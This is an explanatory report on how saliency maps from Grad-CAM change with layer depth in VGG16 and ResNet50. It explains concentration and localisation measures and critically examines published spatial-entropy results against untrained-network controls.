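# Layer depth and the focus of saliency maps in VGG16 and ResNet50

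## The two networks, layerwise saliency maps and the meanings of focus

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a heatmap of how much each part of an image matters to the score an image classifier gives a class, such as "dog". *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains the simplest kind, which takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel (the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly) and shows pixels with large gradients as bright.

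A map can also come from any layer inside the classifier. Maps from early layers tend to pick out edges and other small features, while those from late layers tend to show a few broad patches. Researchers have measured this change in VGG16 and ResNet50. In both networks, training shapes the later layers to tell classes apart, and the layers' grids of values get smaller with depth. Either could make a map look more focused, so a late map that looks focused is not by itself evidence of anything learned.

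### Layers, grids and receptive fields

VGG16 and ResNet50 are both convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small window of learned weights, called a kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the input values under them and adds up the products. The output is a grid of numbers that are high where the input resembles the kernel's pattern. Each layer has many kernels, and each kernel produces one grid, called a channel. A colour image has three channels, and the last layers of ResNet50 have 2048.

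A ReLU, which follows most convolutions, replaces every negative number with zero. Stride is the distance the window moves at each step. With some padding at the border, a stride of 1 keeps the grid the same size, and a stride of 2 halves it in each direction. Max-pooling also slides a window over the grid, but it has no weights and keeps only the largest value in each window.

The receptive field of a value is the patch of the original image that can affect it. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built VGG16 out of 3×3 kernels only, because stacking them widens the receptive field with fewer weights than one large kernel needs. Two in a row cover 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7 with 45% fewer weights than a single 7×7 kernel. Pooling widens the receptive field further. At the last convolution of VGG16's five stages (a stage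 is a run of layers that share one grid), it is 5, 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels wide. In ResNet50's last stage it is more than 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the image. A bright cell in a saliency map from that stage marks one position on the grid, but it could in principle depend on pixels anywhere in the image.

ResNet50 adds the residual block, a group of layers whose output is its input plus a learned correction: y = x + f(x). The path that carries x around the layers is called the shortcut. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual block because very deep networks without shortcuts trained badly. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher error rate than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%) on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1000 classes. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, lower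 than that of the 18-layer network with shortcuts.

The table follows a 224×224 image through both networks.

| Native grid | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | stage 1: 2 convolutions, 64 channels, then max-pooling | (input only) |
| 112×112 | stage 2: 2 convolutions, 128 channels, then max-pooling | one 7×7 convolution with stride 2, 64 channels, then max-pooling |
| 56×56 | stage 3: 3 convolutions, 256 channels, then max-pooling | block1: 3 residual blocks, 256 channels |
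| 28×28 | stage 4: 3 convolutions, 512 channels, then max-pooling | block2: 4 residual blocks, 512 channels |
| 14×14 | stage 5: 3 convolutions, 512 channels, then max-pooling | block3: 6 residual blocks, 1024 channels |
| 7×7 | output of the last max-pooling, no convolutions | block4: 3 residual blocks, 2048 channels |
| none | three fully connected layers | global average pooling, then one linear layer |

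The name block1 is a little misleading because it refers to a whole stage, which contains three residual blocks. Each residual block has three convolutions: a 1×1 that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3, and a 1×1 that restores it. The 50 in ResNet50 is the total of the 48 convolutions in its residual blocks, the first 7×7 convolution and the final linear layer. The 16 in VGG16 is the total of 13 convolutions and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over the grid.

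Both networks halve the grid five times, to 7×7. VGG16 uses max-pooling each time. ResNet50 uses max-pooling once and strided convolution the other four times, including at the start of block2, block3 and block4.

### Why researchers still use them

Both networks remain standard test beds for saliency methods, although they are more than ten years old and nobody would now choose either for its accuracy. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) compares VGG16, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt-t as increasingly complex networks, with VGG16 as the uniform network without shortcuts. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) proposes a new way to combine heatmaps and tests it on VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNet. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compares several methods at different depths of VGG16.

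Researchers use these networks partly out of habit and partly for technical reasons. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) draws its heatmaps on ResNet-50, regardless of the network's accuracy, because the last stage is a "well-established target for Grad-CAM", the most common layerwise method. Kang (2026), in *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors*, works with ResNet-50 and a smaller VGG, and values the VGG design because its grid stays intact within each stage and changes only at the pooling layers. This also makes it easy to identify which step changed a map.

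VGG16 and ResNet50 differ in several ways besides ResNet50's shortcuts, and any of them could explain a difference between their saliency maps. In tests by He and colleagues, VGG16 misclassified 28.1% of ImageNet validation images and ResNet50 22.9%, and ResNet50 needed about a quarter of the arithmetic. The networks also differ in width, final layers and normalisation. ResNet50 rescales the values after every convolution, and the original VGG16 does not. Comparing the plain and residual 34-layer networks, which differ only in the shortcuts, would isolate the shortcuts' effect much better, but saliency researchers mostly use VGG16 and ResNet50.

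### From a layer to a heatmap

A layerwise map uses the activations of one layer, which are the values on its channels for a given image, and the gradients of the class score with respect to those activations. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed by far the best-known method, Grad-CAM, in *Grad-CAM*. Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, counted 31,032 citations for it in July 2025, against 811 for LayerCAM, a later variant.

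Write Aₖ(i,j) for the activation of channel k at row i and column j, y for the score of the class before the final conversion into probabilities, and Z for the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a single weight, its average gradient:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

It then adds up the weighted channels and drops the negative values:

L(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j) )

Here is the whole calculation for a layer with two channels on a 2×2 grid.

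| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Channel 2, gradient | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 1 has an average gradient of 1 and channel 2 an average of −0.5. At the top right, the weighted sum is 1×2 − 0.5×2 = 1. At the bottom left it is −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the places that count in favour of the class, and they expect negative places to belong to other classes in the image. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and localised that class less well.

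The example also brings out what the averaging throws away. Channel 2 has a non-zero gradient only at the top left, where its activation is zero. Averaging spreads that one negative gradient over the whole channel, and it ends up lowering the sum at three cells where the gradient itself was zero. (LayerCAM avoids this by weighting each position with its own positive gradient.)

The effect of averaging the gradients over positions depends on the layer. Averaging loses nothing in ResNet50's last stage, because only global average pooling and one linear layer follow it. The class score is therefore a weighted sum of channel averages, and the gradient is the same at all 49 positions of a channel. Grad-CAM there gives the same map, up to a constant factor, as the older method CAM, which takes its channel weights directly from the linear layer. VGG16 passes its last grid through three fully connected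 layers, which give each position a separate weight. Its gradients therefore vary across positions even at the last convolution, and averaging them loses that variation.

The finished map has the same grid as its layer, and published figures show it enlarged to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. This produces the soft, rounded highlights of a typical Grad-CAM figure. One cell of a 14×14 map covers 16×16 pixels, and one cell of a 7×7 map covers 32×32. If a dog's head is 64 pixels wide, a 7×7 map has about four values for it.

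The layer usually chosen also differs between the networks. For VGG16 it is the last convolution, which has a 14×14 grid, and for ResNet50 it is the end of block4, which has a 7×7 grid. The "final" maps being compared therefore have 196 values for VGG16 and 49 for ResNet50, even though both are 224×224 images after enlargement.

### Three meanings of focus

Papers on saliency maps use the word "focus" loosely. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, report that removing a modest share of the weights from a ResNet-18 improves the focus of its maps, measured by how few pixels hold most of the score. *Hidden Monotonicity* credits one of its methods with "more focus on the whole classified objects", where focus means covering the right thing. A map that covers a whole object will often be spread over more pixels, so it can be more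 focused in this second sense but less focused in the first.

This report distinguishes three properties of saliency maps. Concentration is how much of a map's total score lies in a few places, whether or not those places are correct. From here on, "focus" means concentration unless otherwise qualified. Localisation is how well the high-scoring places fall on the object of the class in question. Class sensitivity is how much the map changes when the target class changes.

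Suppose a photograph has a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom right, and the map for "dog" on a 2×2 grid is 0, 0, 0, 4 (reading left to right, top row first). The map is as concentrated as a four-cell map can be, but its localisation is as bad as possible because all of the score is on the cat. If the map for "cat" is also 0, 0, 0, 4, class sensitivity is zero, even though the cat map looks excellent on its own.

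Guided Backpropagation can fail in this way. It produces sharp pixel-level maps by passing back only positive gradients, but when Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two animals were nearly identical. Grad-CAM's coarse maps highlighted the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". In this example, at least, a map's sharpness is a poor guide to whether it relates to the class.

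### Measuring concentration

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures of concentration against six criteria that such a measure ought to meet, and only the Gini index met all six. Sort the N values of a map from smallest to largest, c₍₁₎ to c₍N₎, and let S be their sum. Then

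G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / S) · (N − k + ½) / N

where k runs from 1 to N. The last factor is large for the small values and small for the large ones, so a map in which the small values hold a good share of the total gets a low index.

The Grad-CAM map from the worked example (3, 1, 0, 0) becomes 0, 0, 1, 3 when sorted, with a sum of 4. The zeros contribute nothing, the 1 contributes ¼ × 1.5/4, and the 3 contributes ¾ × 0.5/4. These add up to 0.1875, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625. The final ReLU accounts for a good part of this value. Suwal and colleagues compute the index on absolute values, and doing the same with the weighted sum before the ReLU (3, 1, −2, 0) gives only 0.42.

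Four equal cells give an index of 0. If only one of N cells is non-zero, the index is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 for four cells. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which applied the index to saliency maps, gives this maximum as 1.0. The difference is negligible for a map with thousands of pixels. The maximum is 0.980 on a 7×7 grid and 0.995 on a 14×14 grid, so the difference is still small, but it can matter when two layers both have values near the maximum.

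Two of the six criteria apply directly to heatmaps. One is that copying every value the same number of times leaves the Gini index unchanged, so enlarging a map by duplicating its cells does not affect the index. Bilinear interpolation can change it, because it creates new values. The other is that adding zeros raises the index, so a blank border makes a map count as more concentrated. The index also does not depend on how the values are arranged, so ten bright cells give the same result whether they are tightly clustered or scattered over the image.

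Chalasani and colleagues also found that training alone can change the index. Networks trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels produced markedly more concentrated maps than normally trained networks, with little loss of accuracy and no reduction in grid size. The experiment used small images, such as handwritten digits, and pixel-level maps, so we can't draw conclusions from it about the layers of VGG16 or ResNet50, but it does show that concentration doesn't depend only on architecture.

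Shannon entropy is the other common measure, and it runs the opposite way, with low values for concentrated maps. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use it under the name "complexity". Divide the absolute value of each cell by the total, so that the cells become shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when one cell holds all the saliency and ln N when N cells hold equal shares. A map with values 3, 1, 0 and 0 has shares of ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, so its H is 0.56, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four cells. Bhatt and colleagues want low complexity because people cannot take in much information at once, but they note that an evenly spread explanation may still be faithful to the model. In their example, two maps that each put everything on a different feature have entropy 0, but their average has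 the highest entropy possible for two features. A layerwise map is a weighted sum over hundreds of channels, so it can also be diffuse even when every channel is sharp.

Unlike the Gini index, entropy changes with the size of the grid. An even map scores 3.89 on a 7×7 grid and 5.28 on a 14×14 grid. Dividing by ln N only partly corrects this. The map 3, 1, 0, 0 then scores 0.41, but the same picture on sixteen cells, with each cell copied into four, scores 0.70. Entropies from two layers are therefore hard to compare unless the maps are first resized to a common grid. Shannon entropy also ignores where the cells sit, which is its main difference from spatial entropy, a measure built on neighbouring pixels.

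### Measuring localisation

The standard test is the pointing game, introduced by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Given an image and the name of an object in it, one computes the saliency map for that class and finds its highest point. The point is a hit if it falls on an object of that class and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of points that are hits, averaged over the classes. Zhang and colleagues allow a margin of 15 pixels around each object to compensate for the coarseness of maps only 7 cells across.

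These are the scores of four toy maps for "dog", with the dog at the top left:

| Map for "dog" | Gini index | Shannon entropy | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.75 | 0 | miss |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.56 | hit |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 1.04 | hit |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.39 | no single maximum |

A raw pointing score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because photographers tend to put objects near the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs, always pointing at the centre scores 69.5%, while simple gradient maps from VGG16 score 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a difficult subset, in which the objects fill less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On this subset, the centre baseline scores 42.6% and the VGG16 gradient maps score 56.8%, a much wider margin. Requiring another class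 also makes the score a better test of class sensitivity, because in a photograph with a single object a map can score a hit without responding to the class.

The pointing game checks only one point on the map. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one of which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant" and so keeps only the most distinctive part of the animal. On GoogLeNet, another 2014 classifier, the subtracted maps scored higher in the pointing game on the same photographs, 85.1% to 79.3%. But at drawing a box around the main object in an ImageNet picture, the subtracted maps failed 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the plain version.

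Other measures use the whole map. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of ResNet50 and a vision transformer on images of the digestive tract, uses both the pointing game and the share of the map's total score that lies inside the lesion. The chance level for that share is the fraction of the image that the lesion occupies. An earlier version of the study measured the share inside the camera's field of view, but this score was dropped because a map could do well on it just by avoiding the dark borders.

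## Spatial entropy of Grad-CAM maps, layer by layer

Muşat and Andonie (2020), in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*, computed Grad-CAM maps at many layers of VGG16, ResNet50 and the older AlexNet, and scored them by spatial entropy. This score is high when neighbouring pixels have unrelated values and low when a pixel's value can be predicted from its neighbours. In the trained networks, it fell with depth from 0.85 to 0.31 in VGG16 and from 0.79 to 0.28 in ResNet50. Late maps are therefore much smoother than early ones by this measure, but they may not be more concentrated, because a smooth map can still be spread out.

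### Merging signs and composing them

Muşat and Andonie started from semiotics, the study of signs, which Helmar Frank had connected with information theory. They took from Frank the idea that larger signs form from smaller ones in two ways. One is merging, as when a handwritten "a", a printed "a" and a capital "A" all count as the same letter. The other is composing, as when letters make up words and words make up sentences.

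They argue that max-pooling merges inputs, because it keeps only the largest of four neighbouring values and so gives the same output for many different inputs. Convolution composes simple patterns, such as edges, into more complex ones. They expected pooling to lower spatial entropy noticeably, and convolution to build up meaning without affecting spatial entropy much.

The argument for merging uses entropy, which measures uncertainty about which of several outcomes will occur. Four equally likely signs have an entropy of 2 bits. If two of them merge, the probabilities become ½, ¼ and ¼, and the entropy falls to 1.5 bits. For composing, Frank's proof uses the inequality H(X) + H(Y) ≥ H(X,Y), which means that a pair of signs has no more entropy than the two signs' separate entropies added together.

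Neither result carries over directly to heatmaps. Spatial entropy is a ratio of two entropies, and merging can raise it. In the repeating row 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, each value determines the next. If 0 and 1 merge into A, and 2 and 3 into B, the row becomes A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, where A can be followed by either A or B. Muşat and Andonie call the theorem a simplification of what happens in saliency maps, so the claim about pooling is best treated as a hypothesis.

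### How the measure works

The first step is to stretch each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 255, which gives 256 possible grey levels. Let p(g) be the fraction of pixels with grey level g. The entropy of single pixels is

H(0) = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

This resembles the Shannon entropy defined earlier for saliency maps, but p(g) is how common a grey level is, not a cell's share of the map's total score. A completely even map therefore has the highest possible entropy under the earlier definition but an H(0) of zero.

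H(0) depends only on how many pixels have each grey level, so shuffling the pixels leaves it unchanged. This is a well-known weakness of Shannon entropy for images, and *Thermodynamics based evaluation of various improved Shannon entropies* compares 23 attempts to fix it. The fix that Muşat and Andonie use is to count pairs of pixels. Let p(g,g′) be the probability that a pixel has level g and the pixel at an offset of (k,l) from it has level g′. They assume that this probability is the same everywhere on the map. The entropy of the pair is

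H(k,l) = −Σ Σ p(g,g′) log p(g,g′)

where the sums run over all 256 × 256 combinations of levels. The relative entropy is then

Hᵣ(k,l) = (H(k,l) − H(0)) / H(0)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the second pixel once the first is known. The denominator is the uncertainty about a pixel when its neighbour is not known. A value of 0 means that a pixel determines its neighbour, and a value of 1 means that it gives no information about its neighbour.

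An older measure averages Hᵣ over every possible offset. Distant pixels are nearly always independent, so this average is close to 1 for most images, and it is also slow to compute. Muşat and Andonie therefore keep only the four adjacent pixels:

spatial entropy = ¼ [Hᵣ(−1,0) + Hᵣ(1,0) + Hᵣ(0,−1) + Hᵣ(0,1)]

Aura matrix entropy is one measure of an image's spatial entropy. Razlighi and Kehtarnavaz (2009), in *A comparison study of image spatial entropy*, tested it and other such measures on artificial images that had the same grey levels in different arrangements. It worked best, although they still found deficiencies in it.

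### A worked example

A 4×4 map whose left half is bright (255) and right half is dark (0) has eight pixels at each level, so H(0) is 1 bit.

Of the 12 pairs of horizontal neighbours, four are bright-bright, four are bright-dark and four are dark-dark. Three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so Hᵣ is 0.585 to the right, and by symmetry also to the left. Of the 12 vertical pairs, six are bright-bright and six are dark-dark. Their entropy is 1 bit, so Hᵣ is 0 in both vertical directions. The average over the four directions is 0.29.

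The table compares this map with four others of the same size.

| 4×4 map | Gini index | Spatial entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Left half bright | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Checkerboard | 0.50 | 0 |
| Diagonal bands (rows 1100, 0110, 0011, 1001) | 0.50 | 1 |
| One bright corner, the rest dark | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| One dark corner, the rest bright | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The first three maps each have eight equally bright cells, so they are equally concentrated, but their spatial entropies cover the full range from 0 to 1. The last two have the same spatial entropy, even though their concentrations differ as much as possible for two-level maps of this size. Swapping bright and dark never changes spatial entropy because the formula uses only how often levels occur together, not which level is high.

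The checkerboard scores 0 because every bright cell has only dark neighbours and vice versa, so it is perfectly predictable but not smooth. Heatmaps seldom look like checkerboards, and for them low spatial entropy usually means that values change gradually across broad patches. But a patch covering the whole image can score as low as a small patch on a dog's nose.

Spatial entropy also depends on the number of pixels. If we enlarge the half-bright map to 224×224 by copying each cell, its spatial entropy drops from 0.29 to about 0.02, because almost every pixel is now next to a copy of itself. The Gini index stays at 0.50. Enlarging a coarse map from a late layer to image size would therefore lower its spatial entropy regardless of what the network learned.

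Measuring the maps on their native grids would cause a different problem. A 7×7 map has only 42 horizontal pairs, so the entropy of a pair can't exceed log₂ 42, or 5.4 bits, even if the neighbours are unrelated. With enough data, a pair of unrelated pixels that use all 256 levels equally would have an entropy of 16 bits. A small grid can therefore make neighbours look more predictable than they are. Muşat and Andonie don't state which size they used, but either choice tends to lower the scores of late layers.

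### The networks and images

Muşat and Andonie used the standard PyTorch versions of the three networks, with weights trained on ImageNet, and modified a public implementation of Grad-CAM to produce a map at each layer. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three max-pooling layers.

They tested the networks on the "beaver" class from the ImageNet training set, which the networks had already seen, and the "kangaroo" class from Caltech101, a smaller collection of about 9000 photographs. They ran the kangaroo test twice, once with the ImageNet weights and once after fine-tuning (further training) on Caltech101. Fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and left out five random images per class for testing. The fine-tuned VGG16 classified 87.3% of these correctly and the fine-tuned ResNet50 92.7%.

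These are the spatial entropies in the trained networks, with the layer names that Muşat and Andonie use:

| Layer | Beaver, ImageNet weights | Kangaroo, ImageNet weights | Kangaroo, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG16** | | | |
| conv1 | 0.8516 | 0.8418 | 0.8369 |
| conv3 | 0.8017 | 0.7883 | 0.7731 |
| conv5 | 0.6742 | 0.6681 | 0.6480 |
| conv10 | 0.5491 | 0.5556 | 0.5429 |
| conv12 | 0.5112 | 0.5127 | 0.4901 |
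| conv13 | 0.4213 | 0.4281 | 0.4135 |
| conv14 | 0.3868 | 0.3994 | 0.3599 |
| maxpool5 | 0.3131 | 0.3238 | 0.3086 |
| **ResNet50** | | | |
| conv1 | 0.7854 | 0.7705 | 0.7633 |
| block1 | 0.6849 | 0.6807 | 0.6794 |
| block2 | 0.5912 | 0.5901 | 0.5820 |
| block3 | 0.4574 | 0.4588 | 0.4607 |
| block4 | 0.2847 | 0.2754 | 0.2862 |

In VGG16's first layer, knowing a pixel removes only about 15% of the uncertainty about its neighbour. After the last pooling layer, it removes 69%. The corresponding figures for ResNet50 are 21% and 72%. The entropy falls at every listed step in both networks, for both animals, with and without fine-tuning. (It also falls over most of the depth of untrained copies, so the decline alone is not evidence of learning.)

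Muşat and Andonie don't report standard deviations or how many images they used, but the differences between the three columns are a rough substitute. For the same layer, the columns differ by at most 0.04 in VGG16 and 0.02 in ResNet50, while the smallest drop between ResNet50's stages is 0.09. The overall decline is therefore much larger than the differences between columns, although two animal classes are a narrow sample of 1000. Small drops are less certain, such as the 0.03 drop for beavers from conv13 to conv14, which is less than the gap between the columns at conv14.

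### Does the drop come at the pooling layers?

AlexNet provides the best evidence for the pooling hypothesis, because its table lists every convolution, ReLU and pooling layer separately. For the beaver images, the entropy changed as follows at the three pooling layers:

| AlexNet layer | Before pooling | After pooling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| maxpool1 | 0.6806 | 0.5252 | −0.1554 |
| maxpool2 | 0.5231 | 0.4147 | −0.1084 |
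| maxpool3 | 0.3928 | 0.3114 | −0.0814 |

These steps account for 93% of the total fall from the first convolution to the last pooling layer. The five ReLUs lowered the entropy by 0.039 in total, and the four later convolutions raised it by a net 0.012. The largest rise was at the third convolution, from 0.4147 to 0.4423, and both kangaroo tests had a similar rise. So, at least in AlexNet, the maps get smoother at the pooling layers and hardly at all in between.

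VGG16 should be a good second test, since its grid also changes only at pooling layers, but the table includes only one of the five. At that layer the entropy fell from 0.3868 to 0.3131, which is 14% of the total fall, and even this step includes a ReLU.

The table also labels one layer "conv14", but VGG16 has only 13 convolutions. The pruning experiment in the same paper also implies 13, since removing eight convolutions left five. Muşat's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, later reprinted the table with the same label. We can't be sure which layers the rows refer to, or where the pooling layers fall between them.

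If conv1 to conv13 are the network's 13 convolutions in order, there is a pooling layer between conv10 and conv12 but none between conv12 and conv13. Yet for the beaver images, the entropy fell by only 0.038 between conv10 and conv12, and by 0.090 between conv12 and conv13. Either the layers are not numbered in this order, or a convolution lowered the entropy more than a pooling layer did.

ResNet50 fits the hypothesis about max-pooling poorly. Its only max-pooling layer comes between conv1 and block1, where the entropy fell by 0.10. The three later drops, of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.17, make up 80% of the total, and all come at stages that start with a strided convolution. The largest drop, between block3 and block4, involves no max-pooling, although Muşat and Andonie write that in all three networks the entropy falls "especially after max-pooling layers".

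The hypothesis could still hold in a broader form, that any downsampling lowers spatial entropy, whether by pooling or by stride. Muşat and Andonie treat strided convolution as a form of merging elsewhere in the paper. The ResNet50 results can't properly test even this version, because each row of the table covers a whole stage. Between block2 and block3, for example, the grid halves once, but the image also passes through six residual blocks with 18 convolutions, any of which could have contributed to the drop. Comparing maps from just before and just after each strided convolution would answer the question, but the table doesn't include them.

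### Can the measure detect composing?

These measurements give little support to the other half of the theory, that convolutions compose signs into larger ones, because the entropy curve would be just as flat between pooling layers if the convolutions did nothing. An anonymous reviewer of Muşat and Andonie's paper pointed out that composing seemed to have virtually no effect on entropy, and asked how the method could detect it. The first draft had treated the flat stretches as confirmation that convolutions were composing. The published version says more cautiously that the results support the hypothesis that merging is more effective at lowering entropy. But it still concludes, because entropy did not fall systematically across convolutions, that composing does more to build signs with meaning. It is well established that convolutions build complex patterns from simple ones, but the evidence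 comes from other work.

In *Signs and Supersigns in Deep Learning*, Andonie and Muşat (2024) later blurred their own division between composing and merging by describing pooling as a combination of filtering and downsampling, and therefore of both. If so, even AlexNet's sharp drops can't be credited to merging alone. They also say that entropy falls with depth in general but not always, which fits AlexNet.

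Another reviewer asked for the saliency maps behind the entropy tables, so that readers could compare the numbers with the pictures. Muşat and Andonie declined, saying that the maps later in the paper already show how saliency maps behave in any network, with scattered regions in early layers and a single connected region in late ones. Those maps come from one photograph of a truck, in versions of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. They illustrate the trend well enough, but they can't show what a score of 0.85 or 0.28 looks like on a full-sized photograph.

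### Using entropy to remove layers

Muşat and Andonie also used the measure to choose which layers to remove from VGG16. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, removed a layer at which the entropy did not fall, retrained the network and repeated the process. Removing eight convolutional layers reduced the number of weights from 15.2 million to 2.1 million, with an accuracy of 89.49%, compared with 89.55% for the full network. Removing a ninth significantly reduced accuracy.

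This shows that VGG16 is far larger than CIFAR-10 requires, but it is weak evidence that spatial entropy identifies the right layers to remove. The order of removal mattered a lot, and starting with the small early layers lowered accuracy by 2% by the third removal. Muşat and Andonie did not compare their rule with a simpler one, such as removing late layers first, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The pruned network has no convolutions left in VGG16's last stage, but that stage has a grid of only 2×2 on 32×32 images, so one could have guessed that they were dispensable without measuring entropy.

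In a follow-up, *Information Bottleneck in Deep Learning* (2022), Muşat and Andonie tracked the spatial entropy of VGG16's maps while the network trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over 50 random training images. In most layers the entropy rose during the first epochs, most abruptly in the early layers, and then levelled off. They saw no later decline within a layer, only drops from one layer to the next, across downsampling. Training thus made the maps of most layers less smooth, whereas maps become smoother with depth.

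## Does the fall in entropy come from training or from the shrinking grid?

Most of the fall in spatial entropy also occurs in untrained networks. As a control, Muşat and Andonie ran the beaver photographs through copies of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 that had random weights but the same layers and grids as the trained networks. The Grad-CAM maps got smoother with depth in these copies too, so the fall they share with the trained networks can't be evidence of learning. Training changes the scores mainly by making early maps rougher, and it makes late maps only slightly smoother.

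### The untrained copies

The table gives the spatial entropy at the first and last listed layers, for the beaver images.

| Network | Trained | Fall | Untrained | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.6830 to 0.3114 | 54% | 0.6816 to 0.3038 | 55% |
| VGG16 | 0.8516 to 0.3131 | 63% | 0.7850 to 0.3443 | 56% |
| ResNet50 | 0.7854 to 0.2847 | 64% | 0.6574 to 0.3019 | 54% |

In absolute terms, entropy falls by 0.44 in the untrained VGG16 and by 0.54 in the trained one. In ResNet50, it falls by 0.36 untrained and 0.50 trained. Muşat and Andonie report the untrained values but don't discuss them for these three networks.

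AlexNet is again the most informative case because its table lists every layer. In the untrained network, its three pooling layers lowered entropy by 0.169, 0.114 and 0.091, each slightly more than in the trained network. Together they account for 99% of the fall. Entropy barely changed between the pooling layers, staying between 0.386 and 0.395 from the third convolution to the last ReLU.

Pooling lowers spatial entropy, as the hypothesis predicts, but does so without any learned weights. This fits poorly with the wider theory, because Muşat and Andonie describe the fall as information becoming concentrated on the way to a successful classification, and a network with random weights classifies no better than chance.

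The control has only one untrained column per network and covers only the beaver images, and Muşat and Andonie don't say how many sets of random weights they tried. In the VGG16 column, conv10 and conv12 have the same value to four decimals (0.5155), which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Blank maps are another possible problem. In an untrained network, the channel weights are about as likely to be negative as positive. If the weighted sum is negative everywhere, Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets the whole map to zero. *Pruning Convolutional Filters via Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Minimization* (2023) applies the same entropy measure to the activations of single channels but excludes all-zero channels because they would score 0. Muşat and Andonie mention no such rule for Grad-CAM maps. If they counted blank maps as 0, the untrained scores are too low.

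### Where training changes the scores

The next table compares the trained and untrained networks layer by layer. A positive difference means that training made the map rougher.

| Layer | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG16** | | | |
| conv1 | 0.8516 | 0.7850 | +0.067 |
| conv3 | 0.8017 | 0.7322 | +0.070 |
| conv5 | 0.6742 | 0.6308 | +0.043 |
| conv10 | 0.5491 | 0.5155 | +0.034 |
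| conv12 | 0.5112 | 0.5155 | −0.004 |
| conv13 | 0.4213 | 0.4035 | +0.018 |
| conv14 | 0.3868 | 0.4288 | −0.042 |
| maxpool5 | 0.3131 | 0.3443 | −0.031 |
| **ResNet50** | | | |
| conv1 | 0.7854 | 0.6574 | +0.128 |
| block1 | 0.6849 | 0.5108 | +0.174 |
| block2 | 0.5912 | 0.4193 | +0.172 |
| block3 | 0.4574 | 0.3398 | +0.118 |
| block4 | 0.2847 | 0.3019 | −0.017 |

Entropy falls further in the trained networks than in the untrained ones, mostly because it starts higher. In ResNet50, the fall is 0.145 larger in the trained network, with 0.128 of the difference due to the higher starting value and 0.017 to the lower final value. In VGG16, the fall is 0.098 larger, with 0.067 due to the higher starting value and 0.031 to the lower final value.

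Training has its clearest effect in the last stage of ResNet50. Each step between the ResNet50 rows halves the grid once in both the trained and untrained networks. From conv1 to block2, entropy falls more in the untrained network (0.238) than in the trained one (0.194). From block2 to block3, it falls by 0.134 in the trained network and 0.080 in the untrained one, and from block3 to block4 it falls by 0.173 and 0.038. Since the grid shrinks equally in both networks, the difference in the last step must come from the weights.

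The gap could mean that training causes the last stage to gather scattered evidence into a single patch, or only that the trained copy started with higher entropy, since both copies end up close to 0.3. At block4 the two differ by 0.017, not much more than the 0.011 spread among the three trained columns. Spatial entropy also doesn't measure whether a smooth patch lies on the beaver.

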